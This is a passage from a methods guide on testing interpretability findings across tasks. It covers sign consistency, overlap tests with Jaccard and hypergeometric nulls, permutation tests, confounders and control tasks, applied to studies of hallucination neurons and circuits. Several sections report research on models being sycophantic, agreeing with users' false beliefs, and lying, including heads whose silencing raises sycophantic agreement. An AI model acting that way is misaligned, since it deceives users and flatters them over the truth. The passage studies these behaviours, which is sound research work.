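If the tasks have equal numbers of questions, a simple estimate of $\tau^2$ is the sample variance of the $y_k$ minus the sampling variance, or zero if the difference is negative. The table shows three invented latents, with 2,000 questions per task.

| Latent | Correlations in the three tasks | One sign? | Average (95% interval) | Estimated $\tau$ |
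|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | yes | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) | 0 |
| 16 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 | yes | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.12 |
| 17 | 0.05, 0.04, −0.005 | no | 0.03 (−0.005 to 0.06) | 0.02 |

Latent 16 is significant at the 0.05 level with the same sign in each task, but the interval for its average includes zero. The interval is for the average across tasks in general, and three results that differ this much give little information about a fourth. Taking the estimates at face value, about 15% of similar tasks would have a negative correlation. Latent 17 fails the same-sign rule, but its three correlations don't differ significantly from each other, so the negative sign may be noise.

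The directional test supports a claim about the tasks in the study. The random-effects average describes a wider population of tasks, and it can be positive even if some of the tasks have negative correlations.

Three tasks are also too few to estimate $\tau$ well. For latent 15, the estimate is zero, but a 95% interval for $\tau$ extends to about 0.12, more than the average correlation. A reasonable compromise is to choose latents with the directional test, then report each task's correlation with its interval, preferably measured on new questions. With ten or more tasks, an estimate of $\tau$ would be worth adding.

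### Same-sign rules in published work

Few, if any, interpretability studies seem to require an effect to have the same sign in every task after an FDR correction. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons but covers only one task. It tests whether each of 24,576 latents of GPT-2 small is associated with failure on that task. It uses Holm's method, which controls the FWER, rather than an FDR correction because a person then has to interpret each significant latent.

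Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, come closer to a same-sign rule. They trained readouts on SAE latents from two Gemma 3 models to predict wrong answers and related outcomes, such as uncertainty, on eight multiple-choice datasets. Each coefficient provided a piece of signed evidence $s_r$, weighted by how well its readout performed on validation questions. They then scored each latent's consistency as

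$$c = \frac{\left|\sum_r s_r\right|}{\sum_r |s_r|}$$

and required a score of at least 0.60, along with evidence from at least two datasets. A score of 1 means that every coefficient has the same sign. If the pieces of evidence are equally strong, 0.60 allows one in five to disagree. With random signs, a latent would reach that score about 38% of the time with five pieces of evidence and 11% of the time with ten. Chance agreement is probably more common than this, since several readouts used the same questions. Four coefficients from one dataset could also outvote a single opposite coefficient from another, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the datasets agree.

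Of the 81,304 candidates in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' main pool, 2,205 passed all of the filters. The filters included limits on how strongly a latent depended on the prompt format, so we can't tell from that count how many failed on sign. The researchers chose 55 of the latents that passed and changed their activations one at a time. When the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options, the effects on the model's preference for the correct answer did not stay in the same direction, and the chosen latents were not detectably more consistent than random active ones. The small size of the effects may explain some of this instability, but a fairly consistent sign in the readouts did not lead to a consistent sign under intervention.

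Other studies ignore the sign when they select components. Lee and colleagues ranked latents by the absolute value of their correlation with risky betting, and a readout they trained on one gambling game gave reversed answers on another. Two tasks can share many latents selected this way even if their correlations have opposite signs, so it's worth separately counting the latents that agree in sign.

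## How is overlap between the components found in different tasks tested?

Many interpretability researchers list the most important components in each task separately, then test whether the lists overlap more than they would by chance. This replaces a test of each component in every task with one test for each pair of lists, and the result depends heavily on how the researcher defines chance.

### Jaccard similarity and the hypergeometric test

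The usual measure of overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ is their Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For example, Cavus and colleagues searched for neurons that predict wrong answers in Gemma 3 4B. They selected 10 neurons using trivia questions from TriviaQA and 8 using biomedical questions from BioASQ. The two sets shared four neurons, so together they contain 14 distinct neurons, and $J$ is 4/14, or 0.286.

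The hypergeometric test gives the probability that two random sets would share at least this many. If the sets have $a$ and $b$ members, and every one of the $N$ components is equally likely to be in each set, then

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(a,b)} \frac{\binom{a}{i}\binom{N-a}{b-i}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

and the expected overlap is $ab/N$. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, so we expect 10 × 8/348,160, or 0.0002, shared neurons. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight BioASQ neurons match, and the probability of four or more matches is approximately

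$$70 \times \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7}{348{,}160^4} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-17}$$

This p-value is so small mainly because the pool is so large. Even one shared neuron would have given a p-value of 0.0002. With sets this small and a pool this large, any overlap is significant, so a significant result doesn't show whether the sharing is slight or extensive.

Jaccard similarity is better for judging how much two sets share, but it depends on their sizes. Sets of 10 and 8 components can't score above 0.8. If two random sets each contain a fraction $f$ of the pool, their similarity is about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.0005 for the top 0.1% of components and 0.026 for the top 5%. Similarities from studies with different cut-offs are therefore hard to compare.

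The hypergeometric test also tests a different hypothesis from the partial conjunction test. In the earlier example, two BH lists of about 1,060 and 6,554 latents shared about 25, far fewer than the roughly 212 expected by chance, even though five latents really mattered in both tasks.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked each model each TriviaQA question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output vector, and averaged this ratio over the tokens that state the answer. They then trained a readout with an L1 penalty, which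 pushes most weights to exactly zero, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

These made up at most 0.035% of the neurons in any model. Gemma 3 4B had about 35, and the readout classified 76.9% of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a readout on the same number of random neurons. On BioASQ the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%. The readout usually worked on questions about invented things too, such as a medicine that does not exist, but in Llama-3.1-8B its accuracy on these questions was 43.1%, lower than the 50.6% for random neurons.

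Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading text, give in when a user disputed a correct answer, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user rather than be truthful.

This is evidence that neurons selected on trivia carry some information about errors in biomedicine. But Gao and colleagues selected neurons only on TriviaQA, so we don't know from their results whether a search on BioASQ would find the same ones. Randomly chosen neurons also did better than guessing in most cases, which suggests that many neurons carry some information about errors.

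### Selecting the neurons again

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of web search questions. They used 2,000 questions from each, and two models: Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. The readouts again predicted errors better than guessing on every dataset. Cavus and colleagues then ran five diagnostics, with these results for Gemma:

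| Diagnostic | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | 19 of 22 selected neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 in size |
| Stability when the questions are resampled | average Jaccard similarity of 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open |
| Agreement with a readout that spreads weight over correlated neurons | 10%, 25% and 0% of the selected neurons are among its top neurons |
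| Suppression compared with random neurons from the same layers | accuracy of 0.472 compared with 0.482 on TriviaQA |
| Overlap between datasets | four neurons for TriviaQA and BioASQ, one for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, none for BioASQ and NQ-Open |

The correlations between neurons probably explain much of the instability. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 and both predict errors, the L1 penalty pushes the readout to use only one of them, and which one depends on chance variation in the sample. Correlations above 0.7 are also too high to come from searching a large pool, since with 500 answers the largest chance correlation among 348,160 neurons would be only about 0.23. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many ordinary neurons have such a close partner, so the selected neurons may not be unusual in this respect, though the choice between two near-copies would still be arbitrary.

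We should therefore compare the similarity of 0.286 between TriviaQA and BioASQ with the 0.47 that Cavus and colleagues got by resampling TriviaQA alone, rather than with 1. Much of the apparent difference between trivia and biomedicine may be noise in the selection of components.

The same problem affects the finding that no neuron was common to all three datasets. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members. So when the researchers resampled the questions, roughly 64% of the selected neurons reappeared for TriviaQA, 82% for BioASQ and 62% for NQ-Open. If a neuron predicted errors in all three datasets and had these chances of being selected in each, it would appear on all three lists only about a third of the time. The NQ-Open list also had only four neurons, and the readout for that dataset was weak.

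So the small overlap is fairly poor evidence that the datasets involve different mechanisms. A better test might first group highly correlated neurons and then measure the overlap between the groups selected for each dataset, so that near-copies count as matches. The null distribution would have to use the same groups.

Cavus and colleagues name neuron 4146 in layer 16 as the best candidate for a shared neuron. It appears in Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in MedGemma's list for BioASQ. The neuron is worth following up, but the two models differ only by fine-tuning (further training), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained separately.

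A second re-test, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), had a more negative result. It covered five models and six domains, including law, finance and code, and measured AUROC, the probability that a readout scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Readouts had an AUROC of 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 when transferred to another. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different neurons, but a readout can also fail to transfer because the same neurons need different weights.

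### Suppression compared with random neurons

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They set the activations of nine selected neurons to zero while Gemma answered 500 TriviaQA questions, and repeated this with five random seeds. Accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472 (p < 0.001). They interpret this as confirming Gao and colleagues' causal claim, with an effect that random neurons do not reproduce.

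But the p-value compares suppression with the unmodified model. Suppressing the same number of random neurons in the same layers gave an accuracy of 0.482, which reproduced 1.4 points of the 2.4-point change. The remaining point corresponds to five questions out of 500, and Cavus and colleagues report no test of whether it is significant. For MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Since suppressing random neurons can shift accuracy by 1.8 points, a one-point difference is weak evidence that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

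The direction of the effect is also odd, because suppressing these neurons should have made the model more accurate if their activity caused hallucinations. Two choices in the re-test might explain why it didn't. Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones, so they may have suppressed some that are more active on correct answers. They also counted refusals as wrong, so a model that became more cautious would appear less accurate. Gao and colleagues' main causal evidence was about compliance, which the re-test didn't measure, so that part of their claim is still largely untested.

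### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much more overlap, this time between the attention heads found in two tasks. In the first, the user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" This tests sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the second, which Pandey calls factual lying, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, and no user expresses a belief. The tasks used different facts.

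For each head, Pandey calculated the average output on prompts with wrong answers, subtracted the average output on prompts with right answers, and used the length of the resulting vector as the head's importance. The two sets are the top $K$ heads in each task, where $K$ is the square root of the number of heads, $N$, rounded up. Two random sets of this size share about one head on average, regardless of the model's size, because $K^2/N$ is about 1.

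Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so $K$ is 15, and the two sets shared 13 heads. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. This fraction is easier to compare between models than the ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap, because complete overlap would be about 14 times chance in Gemma-2-2B but 71 times chance in a model with 5,120 heads.

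Two controls in Gemma-2-2B help identify what the heads have in common. When Pandey replaced the lying task with another factual task that still required a judgment of correctness, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads. When the task no longer required that judgment, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the overlap has to do with correctness and doesn't arise just because both tasks involve questions and answers.

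The importance score ignores direction, so in six models Pandey also measured the cosine between each head's difference vectors in the two tasks. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The average over the top 20 heads was between 0.43 and 0.81, but in five of the six models at least one of those heads had a negative cosine.

### From shared heads to shared connections

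Two tasks could rank the same heads highly for different reasons, so Pandey also used path patching, an intervention on the connections between heads. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces only the signal that one head sends to another (or directly to the output) with the signal from a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects in the sycophancy and lying tasks had a correlation of 0.993. In Phi-4, a larger model from a different company, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

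These correlations may exaggerate how closely the tasks agree. A few connections with very large effects can produce a correlation near 1 even if the effects of hundreds of others are unrelated across the two tasks. In Phi-4, patching from the shared heads restored 90–102% of the difference in output between the two kinds of prompt, while patching from other heads restored almost none. The correlation therefore seems to show mainly that the same heads have the largest effects in both tasks. Knowing the correlation among the large effects alone would help.

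Causal effects of whole heads gave more mixed results. Pandey measured these effects in three models by replacing each head's output in turn. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B, where the original importance score had given 21 shared heads out of 32. Three is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but the gap between the two Llama results suggests that the amount of sharing can depend a lot on how researchers measure importance.

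Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on factual statements only went from 69% to 70%. The heads respond strongly to falsehood in both tasks, but they seem necessary only for resisting the user. Pandey similarly concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

A third task used opinions with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, all three tasks shared 51 to 1,755 times as many heads as expected by chance. These multiples are large because three random sets would almost never share a head. In Gemma-2-2B, 51 times chance is four heads. The direction for agreeing with an opinion was also nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. So opinion agreement uses some of the same heads, but they write different information.

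### Why a uniform null is too easy

The hypergeometric test assumes that every component is equally likely to be selected. This is unrealistic for most models, partly because important components tend to cluster in certain layers. For example, Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with eight heads each, or 208 heads in total. Suppose the top 15 heads for each of two tasks all came from the same four layers, but were otherwise random. Those layers have only 32 heads, so we would expect the two tasks to share 15²/32, or about seven, heads, instead of the one expected if the heads were drawn from all 208.

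A layer-stratified permutation test allows for this. The researcher shuffles the labels of the heads within each layer, which keeps the number of selected heads per layer the same, and measures the overlap again. If the two tasks select $a_l$ and $b_l$ of the $n_l$ heads in layer $l$, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_l \frac{a_l b_l}{n_l}$$

Pandey did this 10,000 times for each of eight models, and the observed overlap was significant in all of them, with p-values below 0.0001. So clustering by layer can't account for all of the overlap. Pandey doesn't report the expected overlap under this null, which would show how much of the observed overlap clustering explains.

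Even within a layer, some components influence the output on almost any task. Pandey found that the overlap with unrelated tasks (sentiment and topic) was four to seven times what a uniform null predicts. The overlap with unrelated tasks is therefore a more useful baseline than chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the 13 shared heads are 12 times the number expected by chance, well above this range. The five heads that remained without the correctness judgment are 4.6 times the number expected by chance, about the same as for unrelated tasks.

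This comparison also weakens one of Pandey's other results. In another task, the prompt told the model to lie. The heads for this task overlapped with those for sycophancy at 5.5 times the chance level in Gemma-2-2B and 7.0 times in Gemma-2-9B. Neither overlap is above the range for unrelated tasks, although both would be significant in a hypergeometric test. The overlap was clearly higher in the other five models, at 10 to 26 times chance. Because multiples of chance depend on the number of heads, it would be better to measure the overlap between unrelated tasks separately in each model.

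SAE latents show the same problem more clearly. Pandey selected the top 100 of 65,536 latents in Llama-3.1-8B for each of three tasks. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.15 latents on average. The sets for sycophancy and lying shared 41, but those for sycophancy and sentiment in film reviews shared 24, and those for lying and sentiment shared 32. The evidence for a specific link between sycophancy and lying is therefore how far 41 exceeds 24 and 32. Pandey reports that the difference between 41 and 24 is significant, and concludes that the latents partly reflect the evaluation of statements in general.

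The researcher in the imaginary study could apply this idea by choosing other outcomes for the same questions, such as whether a question mentions a person or a date. Suppose she selects the top 50 latents for errors in trivia and the top 50 for errors in biomedicine, and the two lists share 12. Under the hypergeometric test, the overlap expected by chance is 0.08 latents. But if the list for trivia errors typically shares between six and eleven latents with the lists for unrelated outcomes in biomedicine, the overlap of 12 is modest evidence for latents specific to errors.

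Another option is to shuffle the error labels within each task, repeat the selection and measure the overlap. As in a single task, this accounts for correlated and rarely active latents. But it removes every real association with the outcome, so it doesn't show how much the latents selected for two unrelated outcomes would overlap. Using both nulls would be sensible, since they rule out different explanations.

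### Permuting domains across 46 tasks

With many tasks, a researcher can test whether the pattern of overlap follows a proposed grouping of the tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as two sums that differ in one number.

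One study scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This approximates how much the output would change if the neuron's activation were swapped between the prompts. The study then selected the top 0.1% of neurons in each task and calculated the Jaccard similarity for every pair of tasks. The average was 12.9% for pairs in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

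The uniform null is of little use here because even sets from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as it predicts. For example, Mistral-Small-24B has about 1.31 million neurons, and each task's set contains 1,311 of them. Two random sets would share 1.3 neurons on average, while sets from different domains share about 81 and sets from the same domain about 262. Han and colleagues fairly describe the domains as using largely distinct neurons, since 81 is only about 6% of a set. But the overlap between a typical pair from different domains would still be significant in a hypergeometric test.

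They instead shuffled the domain labels of the 46 tasks 10,000 times, each time recalculating the difference between the average similarity within domains and the average similarity between domains. The real difference was significant (p < 0.0001), both overall and in each model. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the similarities, so neurons that are important in every task, or that cluster in the same layers, can't produce a significant result by themselves. The test shuffles whole tasks rather than the 1,035 pairs of tasks, which matters because each task appears in 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

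The size of the difference depends on the cut-off. Similarity within domains was 5.4 times the similarity between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%, partly because larger sets must overlap more. Han and colleagues also replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model performed another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 if they didn't.

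A significant result from the domain permutation means that tasks in the same domain have something in common, but not necessarily a type of reasoning. For example, eight of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are versions of the same arithmetic with two or three numbers, written in symbols or words. To test whether similar wording could explain the overlap within domains, Han and colleagues included the similarity between prompts in a regression. The effect of sharing a domain remained significant with each of four measures of similarity, but it was much weaker with the measure based on the meaning of whole sentences (a standardised coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others). Similar wording and meaning may therefore explain a fair amount of the overlap, though apparently not all of it.

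The domain permutation also needs enough tasks to produce a small p-value. With three tasks, two in one domain and one in another, there are only three ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 1/3. Six tasks in two equal groups allow ten groupings and a minimum p-value of 0.1. Eight tasks allow 35 groupings, and eight is the smallest number of tasks that can give a p-value below 0.05 with two equal groups.

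## What besides a shared feature can produce the same correlation in every task?

A correlation can be real in every task, with the same sign each time, and still come from an irrelevant property of the inputs. Suppose that the model makes more mistakes on long questions, so prompt length $L$ has a correlation of 0.4 with wrong answers in each of three tasks. A latent that is more active on long prompts has a correlation of 0.5 with length and no other connection to errors. If its average activation rises linearly with length, its correlation with wrong answers is the product of the two:

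$$r_{zy} = r_{zL}\,r_{Ly} = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$$

With 1,000 questions per task, a correlation of 0.2 has a p-value near $10^{-10}$. The latent will usually pass a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 tests in all three tasks, and it will satisfy the same-sign rule. No correction for multiple comparisons can prevent this, because the latent's true correlation isn't zero.

More data makes it easier for a latent to reach the Bonferroni cut-off through its correlation with length alone. The correlation has to be about 0.38 with 1,000 questions per task but only 0.12 with 10,000, and many more latents will reach 0.12. Randomised networks and layer-stratified shuffling test other explanations, so a latent that tracks length could pass both.

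### The usual confounders

| Confounder | How it could produce the same correlation in several tasks |
|---|---|
| Length | Long questions combine more facts, and some latents are more active on long prompts |
| Answer format | The model favours one option letter or answers in the wrong form, and a latent tracks the layout of the options |
| Difficulty | Rare names and technical terms make questions hard, and latents for rare words are active on them |
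| Token position | Mistakes accumulate late in a long answer, and some latents grow more active with position |
| Wording | The model does badly on one prompt template, and a latent is active on the words of that template |

Question difficulty is the hardest of these to deal with. If a latent is active on rare words, its correlation with errors may not be evidence about how the model makes mistakes. But a latent that represents the model's own lack of knowledge would also be more active on difficult questions, so a researcher who removed the effect of difficulty would remove the correlation she was looking for. She has to decide beforehand which explanations of the correlation she will treat as irrelevant.

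### Circuits for multiple-choice tasks

A circuit is a set of components that account for how a model performs a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Three of the tasks were multiple-choice. Two of these were the easy and challenging halves of ARC, a benchmark of science exam questions, and the third was CopyColors, which asks for the colour of an object described in a passage. The other three tasks were addition, true-or-false logic and completing a sentence with the right name. For each prompt, Li and Subramani estimated how much every component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components they kept for at least half of its prompts.

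The two halves of ARC generally had the most similar circuits. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.76–0.96 for circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and 0.35–0.56 for circuits made of neurons. No other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19 for neurons. The two halves share a subject and a source as well as an answer format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. CopyColors is a better comparison because it has the same format but requires no science. With one of the two scoring methods, its circuits of heads and blocks had a similarity of 0.46–0.86 with ARC's. So a common format may explain a lot of the sharing between large components, but it explains much less of the sharing between neurons.

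The scoring procedure may also have favoured components that handle answer format. It compares each prompt with an altered version that has a different correct answer, and in all three multiple-choice tasks the altered version only reordered the options. Components that carry the letter of the correct option therefore score high. A component that supplied scientific knowledge would do much the same thing on both versions, so it would score low.

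Some components are also important for almost everything the model does. With the other scoring method, switching off a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of those heads sent about three quarters of its attention to the marker that begins every text. A head like that could appear to be shared by almost any two tasks.

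### Templates and scripts

Even within one task, a latent can be important on many prompts because it encodes their shared template. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. In the name-completion task, the model reads a sentence like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and should continue with "Frodo". They found 256 latents that were important on at least half of the prompts, but switching all of them off left accuracy at 100%. Switching off each prompt's own top 10% of latents made the correct name far less probable. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

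This seems plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The top 10% would be at least 1,000 latents per prompt, about four times as many as the shared set, and the two results are based on different measures. A model's confidence in a name can drop a lot without its accuracy falling. The shared latents could therefore have contributed to the answer without being essential.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated language from script, which normally go together. They looked for neurons and latents active mainly for one language or a few, then changed the text and repeated the search. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, shuffling the words within each sentence made little difference, and the Jaccard similarity between the components selected before and after was often above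 0.7. Writing the same sentences in the Latin alphabet had a much larger effect. Similarity with the components for the original script was typically below 0.3, and similarity with those for English was close to zero.

Instability in the selection probably can't explain the second result, since the same procedure gave much more similar lists after shuffling. Failure to read the romanised text isn't the whole explanation either, because the overlap stayed low in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate such text fairly well.

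If a latent is active on Hindi news, Hindi reviews and Hindi exam questions, it could be a Hindi feature, but it could equally be a feature of Devanagari, the script in which all three datasets are written. A fourth dataset in Devanagari wouldn't help distinguish these explanations, but romanising one of the existing datasets would. Latents for surface form can still affect the model's predictions. When Verma and colleagues switched off the Hindi neurons that survived shuffling in Llama-3.2-1B, the model's perplexity on Hindi text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) rose to 2.79 times its normal level, compared with 1.06 times for random neurons.

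### Many rows from few games

Repeated measurement can make null components look significant without any confounder. Suppose that a model plays 100 gambling games of 50 rounds each, and the outcome is whether it made a risky bet. The table has 5,000 rows, but the rounds of one game resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of rounds per game and the correlation between rounds of the same game is $\rho$, then $n$ rows are worth about

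$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, this is 5,000/15.7, or about 320.

That figure applies to an average, such as the overall rate of risky bets. For the correlation between a latent and the outcome, $\rho$ is the product of their separate within-game correlations. If the latent stays constant throughout each game, perhaps because it responds to the opening instructions, the rows are equivalent to 320 independent rows. If the latent's within-game correlation is 0.3, like the outcome's, the product is 0.09 and the rows are equivalent to about 920.

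Treating the rows as independent can produce thousands of false positives. If all 32,768 latents were null but constant within games, about 62% would have a textbook p-value below 0.05, and about 7,400 would pass a Bonferroni correction. With three such tasks, about 370 latents would pass the correction in all three, and about 90 of those would have the same sign each time.

Requiring consistency across tasks removes most coincidental correlations. Li, Sesia and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter*, give the example of a school where keen readers join a book club and one member happens to teach the others chess. Reading and playing chess are then correlated at that school. Other schools have different clubs and different enthusiasts, so we wouldn't expect the same correlation there. But when a researcher tests tens of thousands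 of latents, some coincidences of this kind will repeat across tasks.

The remedy is to treat the game as the unit of analysis. For a permutation test, the researcher gives each game the complete sequence of outcomes from another game, recalculates every correlation and repeats this many times. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another before training readouts for tasks such as tracking nested brackets. Readouts trained on the moved labels did no better than a guess based on position alone. For the brackets, they scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, compared with 0.2423 for such a guess and 1 for readouts trained on the real labels.

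Moving whole sequences also helps control for token position. The outcome of round 10 moves to round 10 of another game, so if risky bets are more common in late rounds, they still are after the shuffle. A latent that only tracks the round number will therefore have about the same correlation in the shuffled and real data, and won't look significant. This is easiest when all games have the same number of rounds.

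When splitting the data, the researcher should likewise put all the rounds of a game in the same half, as with rewordings of a question, because a readout could otherwise learn to recognise individual games. Shuffling outcomes within each prompt template ensures that differences in difficulty between templates can't produce a significant result. Testing a readout on templates left out of its training shows whether its success depends on particular wording.

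### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a readout might succeed because it is good at memorising. They trained readouts to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic content, so a readout can predict them only by learning which word goes with which label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

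A linear readout scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes anything the linear readout missed. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points compared with 26.0). The first layer may do well partly because it makes individual words easier to identify.

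A confounder can also produce high selectivity. Suppose that a readout predicts which answers are wrong using only prompt length. Random labels have no relation to length, so the readout will do badly on the control task and have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property in question, which is too strong if there might be a confounder. Control tasks test what a readout can memorise, and the correlation of a single latent involves almost no memorisation.

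Control tasks are more useful if they target a specific confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two that target token position. Its readouts predict whether inserting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a possible confounder. One control gives every vector from the same position the same random label, to measure how well a readout can identify positions. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other relationship between vectors and labels. All 50 readouts in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5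 7B. Position therefore can't account for all of their success, though another confounder still might.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret control accuracy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that reads out information by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. This made it look less selective than the alternatives, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. This objection seems right for controls based on words, since activations usually identify the word and the readout only has to look up its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, and reports that this doesn't require the careful tuning that Hewitt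 and Liang's readouts need.

### Matching, adjusting and reversing

A simpler defence is to pair each question the model got wrong with one of similar length and format that it got right, and test whether the latent is more active on the incorrectly answered question in the pair. With 2,000 questions and an error rate of 30%, the researcher can form at most 600 pairs, and fewer if she matches on several properties at once.

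Regression uses more of the data. The correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of length from both the latent and the outcome is the partial correlation:

$$r_{zy\cdot L} = \frac{r_{zy} - r_{zL}\,r_{Ly}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{zL}^2)(1-r_{Ly}^2)}}$$

In the opening example, the numerator is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4, which is zero, so the adjustment removes the correlation completely. It works less well when the confounder is hard to measure. Suppose the confounder is difficulty, with the same correlations of 0.4 and 0.5, and the researcher estimates it from another model's error rate. If her estimate has a correlation of 0.8 with true difficulty, the partial correlation is still about 0.08. With 2,000 questions its p-value is about 0.0002, and with 5,000 it would pass the Bonferroni correction. The false association also keeps the same sign in every task. Adjustment can also be incomplete if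 the confounder's effect is strongly curved and the regression assumes a straight line.

A more convincing test is to build a task in which the confounder's relation to the outcome reverses. If the model tends to get long questions right in this task, so that length has a correlation of −0.4 with errors, a latent that tracks only length will have a correlation of −0.2 with errors. The same-sign rule is therefore much more informative with such a task than with tasks that share their confounders.

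The researcher can often do this without writing new questions. Suppose half of her 2,000 questions are long, and the model gets 48% of the long ones and 12% of the short ones wrong. She can swap the two error rates by discarding mostly short questions the model got right and long questions it got wrong, and still keep 500 questions, half of them long. If she instead sets both error rates to 30%, she can keep 800, again half long. Both versions are valid tests for a latent that is related to errors only through length, because she selects questions by length and outcome, never by the latent's activation.

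A latent with a real association can still fail the reversed test. If its correlation with errors is 0.1 for reasons unrelated to length, and length adds 0.2 in the original task and −0.2 in the reversed one, the two correlations will be 0.3 and −0.1. The version with equal error rates avoids this because only the 0.1 remains. Reversing or balancing length doesn't control for confounders the researcher hasn't thought of.

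### Using differences between tasks

Two statistical methods formalise the idea that irrelevant associations should change from one setting to another. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that if we know all the direct causes of an outcome, the way it depends on them should stay the same when other things change. For each setting $e$, they assume

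$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

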